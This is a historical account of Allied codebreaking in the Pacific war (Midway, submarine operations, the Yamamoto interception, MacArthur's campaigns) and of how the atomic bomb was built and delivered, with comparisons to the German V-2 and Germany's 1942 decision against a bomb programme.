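The codebreaking unit in Hawaii, known as Hypo, worked in a basement at Pearl Harbor. Joseph Rochefort, who ran it, was a codebreaker who also knew Japanese. Until 10 December 1941 his codebreakers worked on a different cipher, which the Japanese used for messages between admirals. The Americans never solved it.

The naval history website Station HYPO says that the unit grew from 23 people in June 1941 to 47 in December. Safford counts everyone in the Navy's radio intelligence organization, including the people who ran the listening and direction-finding stations:

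| Group, early December 1941 | Officers and codebreaking clerks | Total staff |
|---|---|---|
| Washington and the Atlantic | 210 | 448 |
| Pearl Harbor and the Pacific | 30 | 186 |
| Corregidor | 28 | 78 |
| In transit to Asia | 26 | 26 |
| Total | 294 | 738 |

The organization started with seven people in 1925 and still had only 147 in June 1940, but it grew fivefold in the next eighteen months. Washington's codebreakers soon ran out of room, as Bletchley's had, and the Navy moved them into a former girls' school in February 1943, according to Dayton Codebreakers' *OP-20-G*.

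The Corregidor unit escaped to Melbourne in three groups between February and April 1942. Melbourne, Hawaii and Washington had earlier relied largely on air mail, but now exchanged newly recovered additives and code groups by radio. Parker (2017) reports in *A Priceless Advantage* that by mid-April, Hypo was sometimes distributing translations within six hours of the Japanese transmission.

Parker also writes in this history, first published in 1993, that the Navy could now read every JN-25 message it intercepted. Nimitz's estimate in late May was much lower. He wrote that his listeners were picking up 60 per cent of the possible messages and that his codebreakers were decoding 40 per cent of those, which comes to about a quarter of the traffic. Many translations also had gaps. Rochefort's analysts therefore relied heavily on other evidence, such as which ships and headquarters were exchanging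 messages, and from where.

Getting the results to Nimitz required little new organization. Edwin Layton, the fleet's intelligence officer, had been friends with Rochefort since they studied Japanese together in Japan. A special telephone connected their offices, and they often spoke several times a day.

### Identifying Midway

The Japanese used short groups of letters for places. Those beginning with A mostly referred to American territory in the central and northern Pacific, and AK was Pearl Harbor. In March 1942 the Corregidor unit identified AF as Midway, a small atoll with an American airfield more than a thousand miles north-west of Hawaii.

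Before the Japanese moved against Midway, they tried to take Port Moresby in New Guinea. Nimitz learned of the plan from decrypts and sent two carriers to the Coral Sea. In the battle there in early May, the Americans lost the carrier *Lexington* and the Japanese lost the light carrier *Shoho*. The invasion force turned back, and neither of the two large Japanese carriers in the battle was ready in time for Midway.

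Over the next two weeks the codebreakers put together the Midway plan from many separate messages:

- On 7 May, Hypo translated the agenda for a conference on air tactics in an amphibious assault.
- On 8 May it linked four carriers with battleships and cruisers in a new striking force.
- On 13 May the codebreakers read a ship's request for charts of the Hawaiian Islands.
- On 18 May they read that the carriers would attack from roughly the north-west over the two days before the landing.

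Washington's analysts disagreed with the Pacific units about AF. Some thought it was a radio designator rather than a place, and others suggested it was Samoa, the American west coast or Hawaii. On 15 May naval headquarters in Washington predicted an offensive against north-east Australia, New Caledonia and Fiji. Rear Admiral Richmond Turner, the chief war planner, told the codebreaking office that its units should assume his views about one Japanese commander were correct unless the files showed otherwise.

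The most famous episode was an attempt to settle the argument. Someone at Hypo supposedly suggested that Midway radio, in plain language, that it was short of fresh water. The instructions went by undersea cable, which the Japanese couldn't intercept. On 22 May, Melbourne translated a Japanese intelligence report that the air unit at AF had only enough water for two weeks.

Parker found no direct evidence of the ruse, although the Japanese report about water survives. Analysts in Melbourne added a note asking Hawaii to check whether the report was genuine, so they apparently didn't know about any trick. The report ended the dispute over AF and removed the remaining doubts in Washington. But Nimitz and Admiral Ernest King, the head of the US Navy, had agreed by 16 May that Midway was a target, and Nimitz had already ordered his carriers home.

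The date of the attack was still unknown because the Japanese used an extra cipher for dates, which Hypo solved on 25 May. Rochefort could then predict an attack on the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, on 3 June and one on Midway on 4 June. On 27 May the Japanese began using new additives, which made almost all new messages unreadable. If Japan had made that change a few weeks earlier, Nimitz would have known far less about the planned attacks.

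Nimitz took a risk by trusting this intelligence. General Delos Emmons, the Army commander in Hawaii, urged him to plan for what the Japanese could do, including attacking Oahu, rather than what they seemed to intend. Nimitz assigned a captain to argue against his intelligence officers at every opportunity, but didn't change his mind. Emmons later apologized. Rear Admiral Robert Theobald, who commanded in Alaska, received similar intelligence but suspected a Japanese trick. He stationed his main force 400 miles south of Kodiak, far from where the decrypts placed the Japanese.

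### What decided the battle on 4 June

The decrypts helped Nimitz most by letting him put all his available carriers in the right place. In mid-May, William Halsey was in the South Pacific with *Enterprise* and *Hornet*. King feared losing carriers and suggested operating their aircraft from shore bases. Nimitz recalled Halsey on 16 May and two days later told him to hurry. NSA quotes General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, as saying that without codebreaking the American forces would have been "3,000 miles out of place". The exact distance is debatable, but he was right that the carriers would probably have missed the battle.

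The decrypts also helped Nimitz hide the location of his carriers from the Japanese. Japan planned to scout Pearl Harbor with flying boats refueled by submarines at French Frigate Shoals, between Midway and Hawaii. Nimitz stationed a ship at the shoals, and the Japanese gave up the flight. At General Douglas MacArthur's suggestion, two American ships in the Coral Sea exchanged radio messages that imitated a carrier force. Japanese analysts then told Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the Japanese fleet, that American carriers were still there.

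But *Yorktown*, the third carrier, was available only because of fast repairs. It reached Pearl Harbor on 27 May with bomb damage from the Battle of the Coral Sea and left on the 30th. Without it, the Americans would have had two carriers against Japan's four.

Yamamoto's plan also helped them. He sent 113 warships and 16 submarines to Midway and the Aleutians, against 47 American warships and 26 submarines, but he scattered them so widely that most couldn't support his carriers. Parker compares the forces that were actually at hand on the morning of 4 June:

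| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 4 | 3 |
| Escorts | 17 | 22 |
| Aircraft, excluding Japanese seaplanes | 229 | 234 on carriers, 110 on Midway |

The Japanese carriers were keeping radio silence, so Nimitz couldn't locate them from decrypts that morning and needed scouts. On 3 June a patrol plane reported the Japanese "Main Body" 700 miles west of Midway. Nimitz knew from the decrypts that the enemy was approaching in several groups, and told his commanders that this was probably the invasion force and that the carriers were elsewhere. At 6.04 the next morning another patrol plane reported aircraft 150 miles out and heading for Midway. An earlier decrypt had suggested that the aircraft would take off only 50 miles from the island.

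The American attacks that followed were badly coordinated. The torpedo planes attacked without enough fighter protection, and most were lost without scoring a hit. *Hornet*'s dive bombers never found the Japanese carriers. *Enterprise*'s dive bombers reached the carriers' expected position and found no ships. Their leader, Wade McClusky, kept searching although fuel was running low. He saw a Japanese destroyer hurrying to rejoin the fleet after hunting an American submarine, and followed its course. His aircraft arrived at about the same time as *Yorktown*'s, and within minutes they had fatally damaged three of the four carriers.

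In *Shattered Sword* (2005), Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully use Japanese flight records and carrier procedures to show that most of the Japanese strike aircraft were still in the hangars when the dive bombers arrived. The Japanese had been too busy launching and landing fighters to bring the strike aircraft up. Older accounts had a large strike on crowded decks, five minutes from takeoff. The timing was therefore less miraculous than those accounts suggest, and some of the credit belongs to the earlier attacks, including those from Midway itself, that kept the fighters busy.

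Chance still mattered a great deal. Only a few dive bombers attacked *Akagi*, the Japanese flagship, and a single direct hit started fires that the crew couldn't put out. That afternoon American dive bombers hit the fourth carrier, *Hiryu*, but her aircraft had already crippled *Yorktown*, which a submarine later torpedoed.

Japan could have made better use of its own intelligence. Its analysts noticed that 72 of 180 messages from Pearl Harbor were marked "urgent", and suspected that American ships were at sea. Yamamoto didn't pass this on to his carriers, either to keep radio silence or because he assumed Tokyo had told them.

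Nimitz thought codebreaking deserved a "major share of the credit for the victory at Midway", and that seems fair. Codebreaking got an American force of nearly equal strength into position for an ambush, which would otherwise have been very unlikely. But the battle could still have gone the other way if McClusky had turned back. Japan lost four carriers that it could not soon replace, so the advantage was strategic. The victory came about three months after the codebreakers began to read JN-25 again, and the Navy won it with carriers, aircraft and tactics it already had.

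On 7 June the *Chicago Tribune* and other newspapers nearly exposed the codebreaking by reporting that the Navy had known about the Japanese plans. The *Tribune*'s reporter, Stanley Johnston, had apparently seen Nimitz's list of Japanese ships while travelling home on a transport. The government began a prosecution and then dropped it, partly because the British warned that a trial would make things worse. Japan changed JN-25 again in August, only two months after the previous change. The Navy's codebreakers blamed the article, but nobody has established whether the Japanese noticed it.

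### Submarines and torpedoes

Japan, like Britain, depended on ships for oil, food and raw materials. American submarines could attack those ships far more efficiently if they knew where to wait. According to Safford's history, in October 1940, before the United States entered the war, its Navy considered Japan's merchant-ship code 99 per cent readable. Japan later introduced new codes, and from early 1943 the Americans were regularly reading the main convoy code.

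Japanese convoys reported where they expected to be at noon on each of the following days, so that commanders could protect them. A decrypt could therefore give a convoy's route well in advance. Jasper Holmes, a former submarine officer on the codebreaking staff at Pearl Harbor, passed the positions to the submarine headquarters. Its operations officer radioed them to any submarine close enough to reach the route.

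As with evasive routing in the Atlantic, this needed little more than a plotting room and a few trusted people. But for almost two years the submarines' main torpedo, the Mark 14, was so unreliable that it wasted much of the information. It had three separate defects:

1. It ran about ten feet deeper than its setting, so it often passed harmlessly under the target. Submarine officers in Australia proved this in June 1942 by firing torpedoes through a fishing net and measuring the holes.
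2. Its magnetic exploder, which was supposed to go off beneath a ship's keel, often went off too early or failed altogether. Nimitz ordered his submarines to disable it in June 1943.
3. Its contact exploder often failed when the torpedo hit a ship squarely, because the impact jammed the firing pin. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* fired one torpedo after another into a large, motionless tanker, and most of them didn't explode. Tests in Hawaii then found the cause, and modified pins reached the submarines that autumn.

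Each defect had made the next harder to find. While torpedoes ran too deep, for instance, nobody could be sure how well the exploders worked. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which had designed the weapon and barely tested it with live warheads, also spent months blaming the crews.

Submarines sank about 700,000 tons of Japanese shipping in 1942, 1.5 million in 1943 and 2.7 million in 1944. After the war, the Joint Army-Navy Assessment Committee checked the claims against Japanese records. It credited American submarines with sinking 201 warships and 1,113 merchant ships. The merchant ships totalled about 4.8 million tons, more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost.

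Better torpedoes and decrypts explain only part of the increase in 1944. The Navy also had more submarines, better radar, bases closer to Japan and more aggressive captains, while Japan was slow to organize convoys and had too few escorts. Submarines also found many ships by ordinary patrolling. But the timing shows that knowing where a convoy would be was much less useful before the autumn of 1943 than afterward, because more accurate decrypts couldn't make up for faulty firing pins.

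### The interception of Yamamoto

In April 1943 the codebreakers read a JN-25 message that gave the timetable for Yamamoto's visit to bases near Bougainville, in the Solomon Islands. It included the type of aircraft, the number of escorting fighters and the arrival time on 18 April. Station HYPO lists this among the Hawaii unit's contributions, although analysts elsewhere also worked on the message.

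Nimitz asked Layton whether Japan had anyone as good as Yamamoto to replace him, and Layton thought not. The attack was possible only because Army P-38 fighters on Guadalcanal could just reach the area with extra fuel tanks. Sixteen of them flew more than 400 miles, low over the sea, and met the Japanese aircraft almost exactly on time. They shot down both bombers, and Yamamoto died in one of them.

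The operation took about four days from decrypt to result and used existing aircraft and pilots. The American gain is harder to judge. Japan lost its best-known admiral, but it had already lost the carriers and experienced aircrews he would have needed to regain the initiative. The Americans also risked exposing their codebreaking, since the Japanese might well have asked how enemy fighters came to be waiting there. They spread a story that Allied lookouts on the islands had seen the aircraft, and Japan went on using versions of JN-25 until 1945.

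### MacArthur and the army codes

The Japanese army's codes took much longer to break than the navy's. Most of the army had been fighting in China, where it sent fewer long-distance radio messages, and NSA notes that American stations couldn't pick these up as easily. As the army spread across the Pacific islands, it had to use radio more. In April 1943, Allied codebreakers in Australia, India and Washington broke into the army's shipping code, but they could not yet read most messages between its headquarters.

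MacArthur, who commanded Allied forces in the south-west Pacific, began receiving naval intelligence in March 1942 but made little use of it at first. Before the Battle of the Coral Sea, his intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, doubted that the Japanese were heading for Port Moresby, although the Navy's analysts were confident that they were. Parker finds that MacArthur's headquarters preferred reports from aircraft and coastal lookouts, and seldom passed decrypted information to naval commanders.

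Naval decrypts became more useful to him when his air force could act on them. In early March 1943 they gave warning of a convoy carrying troops from Rabaul to Lae, in New Guinea. American and Australian aircraft sank all eight transports and four of the eight destroyers in the Battle of the Bismarck Sea. The airmen had recently learned to attack ships from very low altitude, after high-level bombing had mostly missed.

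The breakthrough against the Japanese army's main code came from captured code books. In January 1944 a retreating Japanese division buried the books in a metal trunk near Sio, on the New Guinea coast, and an Australian soldier searching for mines found them. Staff in Brisbane dried and photographed the wet pages. For the next few months the Allies could read large numbers of Japanese army messages.

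The decrypts showed that the Japanese expected MacArthur to land near Wewak or Hansa Bay, where they had strong forces, and that few combat troops were defending Hollandia, much further west. MacArthur decided to skip the strongpoints and land at Hollandia. Allied bombers destroyed most of the Japanese aircraft there in late March and early April, and his troops landed on 22 April against very little resistance. The landing stranded tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers to the east.

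Edward Drea's *MacArthur's ULTRA* (1992), the main study of this intelligence, treats Hollandia as the clearest case of decrypts shaping one of MacArthur's campaigns. Even there, decrypts weren't enough. Hollandia was beyond the range of most of MacArthur's land-based fighters, so he had to borrow carriers from Nimitz, and he needed enough landing craft to put whole divisions ashore.

Drea also shows that MacArthur tended to use decrypts only when they supported what he already wanted to do. In July 1944 the stranded Japanese army attacked the Allied position at Aitape, east of Hollandia. Decrypts had revealed the plan weeks before, but the expected dates kept passing without an attack, and Willoughby's staff had begun to doubt that one would come. The Japanese broke through part of the American line on the night of 10 July, and the Allies needed about a month of hard fighting to defeat them.

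## Building and delivering the atomic bomb, 1939 to August 1945

Bletchley Park had almost 9,000 staff at the end of the war, while the Manhattan Project had more than 125,000 at its peak, most of whom built or ran factories. Dropping the bombs took much less new organization. The US Army Air Forces needed to add only one small bomber group because they already had a suitable aircraft, an island base within range of Japan and control of the air over the targets.

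### Fission and critical mass

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles in an atom's nucleus. They found barium among the products, although a barium atom is little more than half as heavy as a uranium atom. Lise Meitner, a former colleague who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process Frisch named fission. The pieces weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the lost mass becomes energy, as Gosling (2010) explains in *The Manhattan Project*, a US Energy Department history.

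Each fission also releases two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei and so start a chain reaction. Suppose that two neutrons from every fission go on to split another nucleus. One fission leads to two, then four, then eight, and after 81 rounds the total is

2⁸¹ − 1 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴

which is about the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb each round takes roughly a hundredth of a microsecond, so the whole process is over in less than a millionth of a second. A kilogram that splits completely releases as much energy as about 17,000 tons of TNT.

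Half of that energy comes from the last round. If the hot metal expands and stops the reaction five rounds early, the bomb releases only about 3 per cent of that energy. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account that the US government released days after Hiroshima, traces almost all of the project's technical difficulties to the very short time available for the reaction.

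A small lump of uranium can't sustain a chain reaction because too many neutrons escape through its surface. Doubling the diameter of a ball gives it four times the surface but eight times the volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. At the critical size, fission produces as many neutrons as the lump loses, and the mass of a lump that size is called the critical mass. Above it, some stray neutron will always set off the reaction. A bomb therefore has to keep its material below the critical size until the moment of use, then rearrange it extremely fast. A dense shell called a tamper helps by reflecting neutrons back and holding the material together slightly longer.

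### From a small committee to a full programme

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that the refugee physicist Leo Szilard had helped draft. It warned that "extremely powerful bombs" might be possible and that Germany seemed to be working on uranium. Roosevelt set up a committee, but the work stayed small for two years. The government spent about $15 million on fission research from 1939 to 1941, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's 2019 encyclopedia article *The Manhattan Project*. In 1944 the Army was spending that much every six days.

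The main obstacle was that natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights. Only uranium-235, about one atom in 140, can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and his colleague James Conant understood how hard separating the two would be and doubted that it was worth the money and the scientists.

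British calculations changed their minds. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees in England, estimated that about a kilogram of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. This was far too low, since the Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. But their work led a British committee to report in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. That summer the physicist Mark Oliphant went to the United States to find out why nobody there was acting on the report. In 1942 Bush recommended an all-out effort, and Roosevelt approved it, apparently without asking anyone else.

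That December, Bush estimated the cost at $400 million. The final cost was about five times that (Wellerstein 2013, *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*). Hardly anyone could object, because the administration had deliberately kept the project from Congress.

### Separating uranium-235

Chemical methods were no help, because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Engineers had to exploit the small difference in weight.

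In gaseous diffusion, pumps push a uranium gas through a barrier full of microscopic holes. The lighter molecules move slightly faster on average, so slightly more of them get through. The two kinds of molecule have weights of 349 and 352, and Smyth gives the best possible improvement from one barrier as

√(352/349) ≈ 1.0043

The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 therefore rises by less than half of one per cent. To get from one part in 140 to the 90 per cent purity that Smyth uses as his example, it has to rise by a factor of about 1,260. Even with perfect barriers, this takes

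ln 1,260 / ln 1.0043 ≈ 1,660

stages in succession. Each stage needs its own pumps and leak-proof pipes, and returns part of its gas for another pass. The plant that did this, K-25 at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, cost $512 million and was the most expensive single site in the project.

A second Oak Ridge plant, Y-12, separated the two uranium isotopes by sending streams of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bent the paths of the lighter atoms slightly more, so the two isotopes arrived in slightly different places. Because copper was scarce, the project borrowed more than 13,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to make the magnet coils. Many of the operators were young women who turned dials to keep a needle in position and did not know what the machines were for.

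Nobody knew in 1942 which method would work on a large scale, so the project built both plants at once. Smyth acknowledges that it could have saved money by waiting months or years for better processes, but time mattered more. A third and much cheaper plant used heat to separate the isotopes. None of the three could easily do the whole job alone, and in 1945 the engineers ran them in sequence:

| Plant | Uranium-235 going in | Uranium-235 coming out |
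|---|---|---|
| S-50, thermal diffusion | 0.72% | 0.86% |
| K-25, gaseous diffusion | 0.86% | 23% |
| Y-12, electromagnetic | 23% | 84% on average |

All this took a great deal of electricity, although less than people often say. In *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, Reed calculates from the records that Oak Ridge used about 0.9 per cent of the power generated in the United States in August 1945, the month of highest use. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer in charge of the Manhattan District, wrote in his memoirs that the share was one-seventh. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of Oak Ridge's share of the Tennessee Valley Authority's capacity, which was about one-eighth. By Reed's figures, Y-12 alone used about a hundred times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb released.

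### Making plutonium

The other route to a bomb used the abundant uranium-238. When a nucleus of uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns within days into plutonium-239, which hardly exists in nature. Plutonium-239 sustains a chain reaction even more readily than uranium-235, so a bomb needs less of it. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can separate the two.

Making plutonium in quantity required a nuclear reactor, in which a chain reaction runs slowly and under control. A reactor can use ordinary uranium if it also contains a moderator, such as graphite, that slows the neutrons. Slow neutrons are much more likely to split the few uranium-235 nuclei in the fuel. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor at the University of Chicago in December 1942, with 47 tons of uranium.

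The chemical company DuPont then built three far larger reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, where the Columbia River could cool them. The first started up in September 1944 and shut itself down within hours, because one of the products of fission was absorbing neutrons. DuPont's engineers had insisted on room for about a third more fuel than the physicists had asked for, and the extra fuel solved the problem. The used fuel was so radioactive that workers had to dissolve it and extract the plutonium by remote control, behind thick concrete walls. A ton of fuel yielded about 225 grams of plutonium, so the Nagasaki bomb, which contained a little over six kilograms, required more than 27 tons of fuel.

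### Implosion and the reorganization of Los Alamos

The Los Alamos laboratory, which opened on a remote plateau in New Mexico in the spring of 1943, designed and built the bombs. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley, directed the laboratory. General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had helped to build the Pentagon, ran the whole Manhattan Project.

The first bomb design worked like a gun. A charge of ordinary explosive would fire one piece of uranium or plutonium down a barrel into another, at speeds close to those of normal artillery, and together the pieces would exceed the critical mass. The danger was predetonation, in which a stray neutron starts the chain reaction while the pieces are still coming together, and the material blows itself apart before releasing most of its energy.

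Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist at Los Alamos, was studying an alternative called implosion, with little support. Explosives arranged around a ball of plutonium would squeeze it from all sides at once. Squeezing brings the nuclei closer together, so a neutron is more likely to hit one before it escapes. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts it to a quarter. A ball that was safely below the critical mass would suddenly be well above it. The mathematician John von Neumann visited late in 1943 and argued that a faster, more powerful implosion would prevent predetonation and need less plutonium. His argument impressed Oppenheimer, but the gun remained the main plan.

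The gun design failed for plutonium in the summer of 1944. Plutonium-239 that stays in a reactor can absorb another neutron and become plutonium-240, which often splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons. Early samples, made in particle accelerators, contained very little plutonium-240. The first plutonium from a trial reactor at Oak Ridge contained much more, and no practical gun could bring the pieces together fast enough. Los Alamos dropped the plutonium gun on 17 July, according to an online history by the Department of Energy.

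Hanford had already taken a large share of the budget, and its plutonium was now useless unless implosion worked. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion. One new division, under Robert Bacher, designed the bomb and ran implosion experiments. Another, under the chemist George Kistiakowsky, developed the explosive charges, which had to go off almost simultaneously and produce a nearly perfect spherical shock wave. Explosives engineers had barely attempted this before.

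On 7 August 1944 Groves gave General George Marshall a new timetable, promising a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945 and one or two more by the end of that year. Implosion bombs might come in the second quarter of 1945 if the experiments went well. The forecast for the uranium bomb was almost exactly right. Los Alamos was confident enough in the gun design to use it without a full test, and had too little uranium to spare for one. Implosion was less certain, so the laboratory tested a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. It exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT.

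A small technical group did decisive work on the bomb, as at Bletchley. But the project's success in 1945 also depended on having two routes to a weapon. If it had built only Hanford to save money, it would have had no reliable design for the year after July 1944. With only Oak Ridge, it would have had a single bomb in August 1945.

### How large the project was

"Lab-scale" is a fair description of the fission research of 1939 to 1941. It doesn't fit what came afterwards. Most of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, as Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* records in its figures to the end of 1945:

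| Part of the project | Cost in wartime dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford | $390 million | 21% |
| Uranium and other special materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |
| Total | $1,890 million | |

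Los Alamos and the other research together made up about 8 per cent of the project's cost. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) adds that nearly three-quarters of the total went on plant (probably construction and large one-off purchases) and the rest on running it.

Most of the money bought factories that could go on making bombs, so later bombs were cheaper than they look. But nobody could have built the first one without the factories, so a state in a hurry has to pay for them. Oppenheimer made a similar point to Congress in 1945, when he said he deplored the tendency of scientists, including himself, to pretend that they had done the job with their own hands.

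Los Alamos employed only a small share of the Manhattan Project's workers. The project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944 (Wellerstein, 2013, *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*). Los Alamos had a little over 2,500 people at the end of the war, about 2 per cent of that peak, and many of them were engineers, chemists, metallurgists and support staff. Physicists are prominent in the usual story partly because the government could safely publish the physics after the war, while much of the engineering stayed secret.

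Far more people passed through the project than worked on it at any one time. At Hanford, 20 per cent of construction workers left each month, and some of those who resigned blamed the working or living conditions. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, which would be nearly 1 per cent of the American labour force. His estimate is approximate because he assumed an average turnover rate.

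The project looks more affordable next to the whole economy. In 1944, its most expensive year, it cost $939 million, about 0.4 per cent of American national output. In 1996 dollars, Brookings puts the bomb's total cost through August 1945 at $20 billion, compared with $24 billion for American small arms, excluding ammunition, and $64 billion for tanks.

The project strained some resources more than the averages suggest. An official estimate from 1943 put its share of the Army's construction labour at more than half. Groves could get this labour because his project had the highest priority of any in the war. The United States had the resources to take this risk while also equipping its own forces and many of its allies' forces. Britain, which had done much to persuade the Americans that a bomb was possible, did not, and sent its scientists to join the American project.

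### Bombers, training and Tinian

The uranium and plutonium bombs each weighed between four and five tons, and an aircraft had to carry one about 1,500 miles to Japan and get its crew home. The Boeing B-29 could do this. The Army had asked for a bomber of this kind early in 1940, long before it had any plan for an atomic bomb. The B-29 first flew in September 1942 and began bombing Japan in June 1944. Its development and production cost about $3 billion, roughly 50 percent more than the atomic bomb cost.

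Adapting the B-29 to carry the atomic bomb cost far less than developing the bomb. In a programme called Silverplate, which began in September 1943, engineers changed the bomb bays of some B-29s and removed the armour and most of the guns so that the aircraft could fly higher and faster. Brookings counts 46 modified aircraft by September 1945 and estimates that modifying them, training their crews and supporting them in the Pacific cost $76 million in 1996 dollars. That is roughly $7 million in wartime money, compared with nearly $1.9 billion for the bomb project. The figure probably excludes the price of the aircraft, which would add about $30 million.

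The Army Air Forces created the 509th Composite Group in December 1944 under Colonel Paul Tibbets. It had about 1,770 officers and men and a single combat squadron of 15 B-29s, while an ordinary B-29 group had three squadrons. It was called "composite" because it also had its own transport aircraft, military police, maintenance crews and a squadron of specialists to handle the atomic bombs. At Wendover, a desert airfield in Utah, the crews practised dropping one heavy bomb accurately from 30,000 feet and then turning sharply away from the blast. In July 1945 they began bombing Japan with "pumpkins", ordinary high-explosive bombs with the shape and weight of the plutonium bomb.

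The 509th flew from Tinian, in the Mariana Islands. American marines had captured the island in the summer of 1944, soon after the larger battle for neighbouring Saipan, where about 3,000 Americans died. Navy construction battalions then built some of the world's largest airfields there for the conventional bombing of Japan. The 509th needed a separate compound, buildings where scientists could assemble the bombs, and pits for hoisting them into the aircraft, because the bombs were too big to roll underneath.

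On 6 August the *Enola Gay* flew to Hiroshima with two other B-29s and no fighter escort. It had almost no guns and was carrying the only uranium bomb in existence. The US could hardly have taken this risk against strong air defences, but Japan rarely sent fighters against a few planes at high altitude, because it was short of fuel and trained pilots and was saving its remaining aircraft for the expected invasion.

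The second mission, on 9 August, went badly and depended even more on what other forces had already done. A faulty pump left the crew of *Bockscar* unable to use part of their fuel. Cloud and smoke hid their first target, Kokura, so they went on to Nagasaki. They then had too little fuel to reach Tinian or even Iwo Jima, and landed with nearly empty tanks on Okinawa, which American troops had finished capturing only in June.

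By the definitions used for the codebreaking cases, this was integration, not force transformation. The 509th was tiny beside the rest of the bomber force, which sent more than 800 B-29s over Japan on one night at the start of August. The 509th's missions also fitted that force's existing campaign against cities. On the night of 9 March 1945, General Curtis LeMay had sent about 300 B-29s to burn Tokyo with some 1,700 tons of incendiaries, killing perhaps 100,000 people. The Target Committee, the officers and scientists who recommended where to drop the atomic bombs, also looked for large cities.

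But the addition was small only because the existing force was so large. The United States had spent the previous five years building long-range bombers, training crews and fighting its way across the Pacific. A state with two atomic bombs but no such force would have needed another way to deliver them.

Although only three weeks separated the desert test from Hiroshima, the Army Air Forces had been preparing for nearly two years, because Groves told them what was coming. They could work on integration while the scientists were still solving implosion. British field commanders had no such time to prepare for Ultra in 1940.

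### The V-2

Germany also had an advanced weapon, the V-2, but it did very little for the German war effort. It was the first long-range ballistic missile. It carried a warhead of about a ton some 200 miles and came down faster than sound, so its victims had no warning and the Allies could not shoot it down. From September 1944 to March 1945 the Germans fired about 3,000, mostly at London and Antwerp.

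The rockets killed roughly 5,000 people and didn't change the course of the war. Their 3,000 warheads together weighed less than twice as much as the incendiaries LeMay's bombers dropped on Tokyo in one night. The rockets often missed by several miles, so the Germans couldn't use them to destroy a particular dock or bridge, and Antwerp went on unloading Allied supplies. Each rocket could also be used only once, unlike a bomber, which could fly again the next week.

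Estimates of what the German army's rocket programme cost vary widely. The historian Michael Neufeld, in *The Rocket and the Reich* (1995), puts it at about half a billion wartime dollars, a quarter of what the Manhattan Project cost, though Germany's economy was much smaller than America's. Concentration camp prisoners built the missiles in tunnels near Nordhausen, and more people died there than in the missile attacks.

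The V-2 had most of the features that make the atomic bomb attractive as a precedent. A gifted technical team solved a very hard problem, and the German army could use the result with a few mobile launching units while the rest of its forces carried on as before. The V-2 was even a better means of delivery than the aircraft that carried the bomb, since it needed no control of the air. But its payload wasn't worth delivering. The warhead weighed one ton, while the Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. Even if the Germans had built a bomb like the American ones, a V-2 couldn't have carried it, because those bombs weighed more than four times what the rocket could lift.

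Easy integration is therefore no guide to how much a new weapon will achieve.

### Germany's decision in 1942

The Germans began studying fission for military use in 1939, at about the same time as the Americans. Early in 1942, German Army Ordnance reviewed the work to decide whether it deserved a major effort. Its officials concluded that a bomb was possible in principle but would be expensive and risky, and would come too late to affect the war, which they still expected to win soon. That June the physicist Werner Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb was years away. Germany kept only a modest reactor programme, which never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

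Wellerstein attributes Germany's failure to build a bomb mainly to a decision about resources. His account is more convincing than the view, common among writers, that German physicists lost a race through some error. Gosling, for example, stresses the government's failure to settle on a coherent strategy. The Germans made mistakes, but they knew enough in 1942 to understand what a bomb would involve. Their estimate of the uranium-235 needed was closer to the truth than the over-optimistic one by Frisch and Peierls that helped start the Allied programme, and their more realistic view of the difficulty helped stop the German programme.

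In hindsight the German decision was reasonable. The American bomb was ready three months after Germany surrendered, although the United States had far more money and nobody was bombing its factories. A German plant on the scale of K-25 would have been an obvious target. Germany never began the industrial stage, and Wellerstein considers this much more important than how well Heisenberg understood chain reactions.

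Germany had dropped out of the race for the bomb in the same year that the Americans committed themselves to it. The Americans had no good evidence of this until late 1944, when an intelligence mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies into Europe and found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. By then the project had passed its most expensive month, August 1944, when it spent $111 million. The Americans led in 1945 in large part because they had worked fast, but also because no other power had made a comparable effort.

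Learning the truth about Germany's bomb programme didn't stop the work. Groves and Marshall had already agreed in August 1944 that Germany might surrender before any bomb was ready and that Japan was the more likely target. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because the German threat had been his reason for joining, but almost everyone else stayed. In June 1945 a group at the University of Chicago under James Franck argued against using the bomb on a city without first demonstrating it to Japan. Oppenheimer and three other senior scientists advised the government that they could see no demonstration likely to end the war. In late July Groves drafted the order for the attacks, which allowed the first bomb to be dropped after about 3 August and the others as soon as they were ready.

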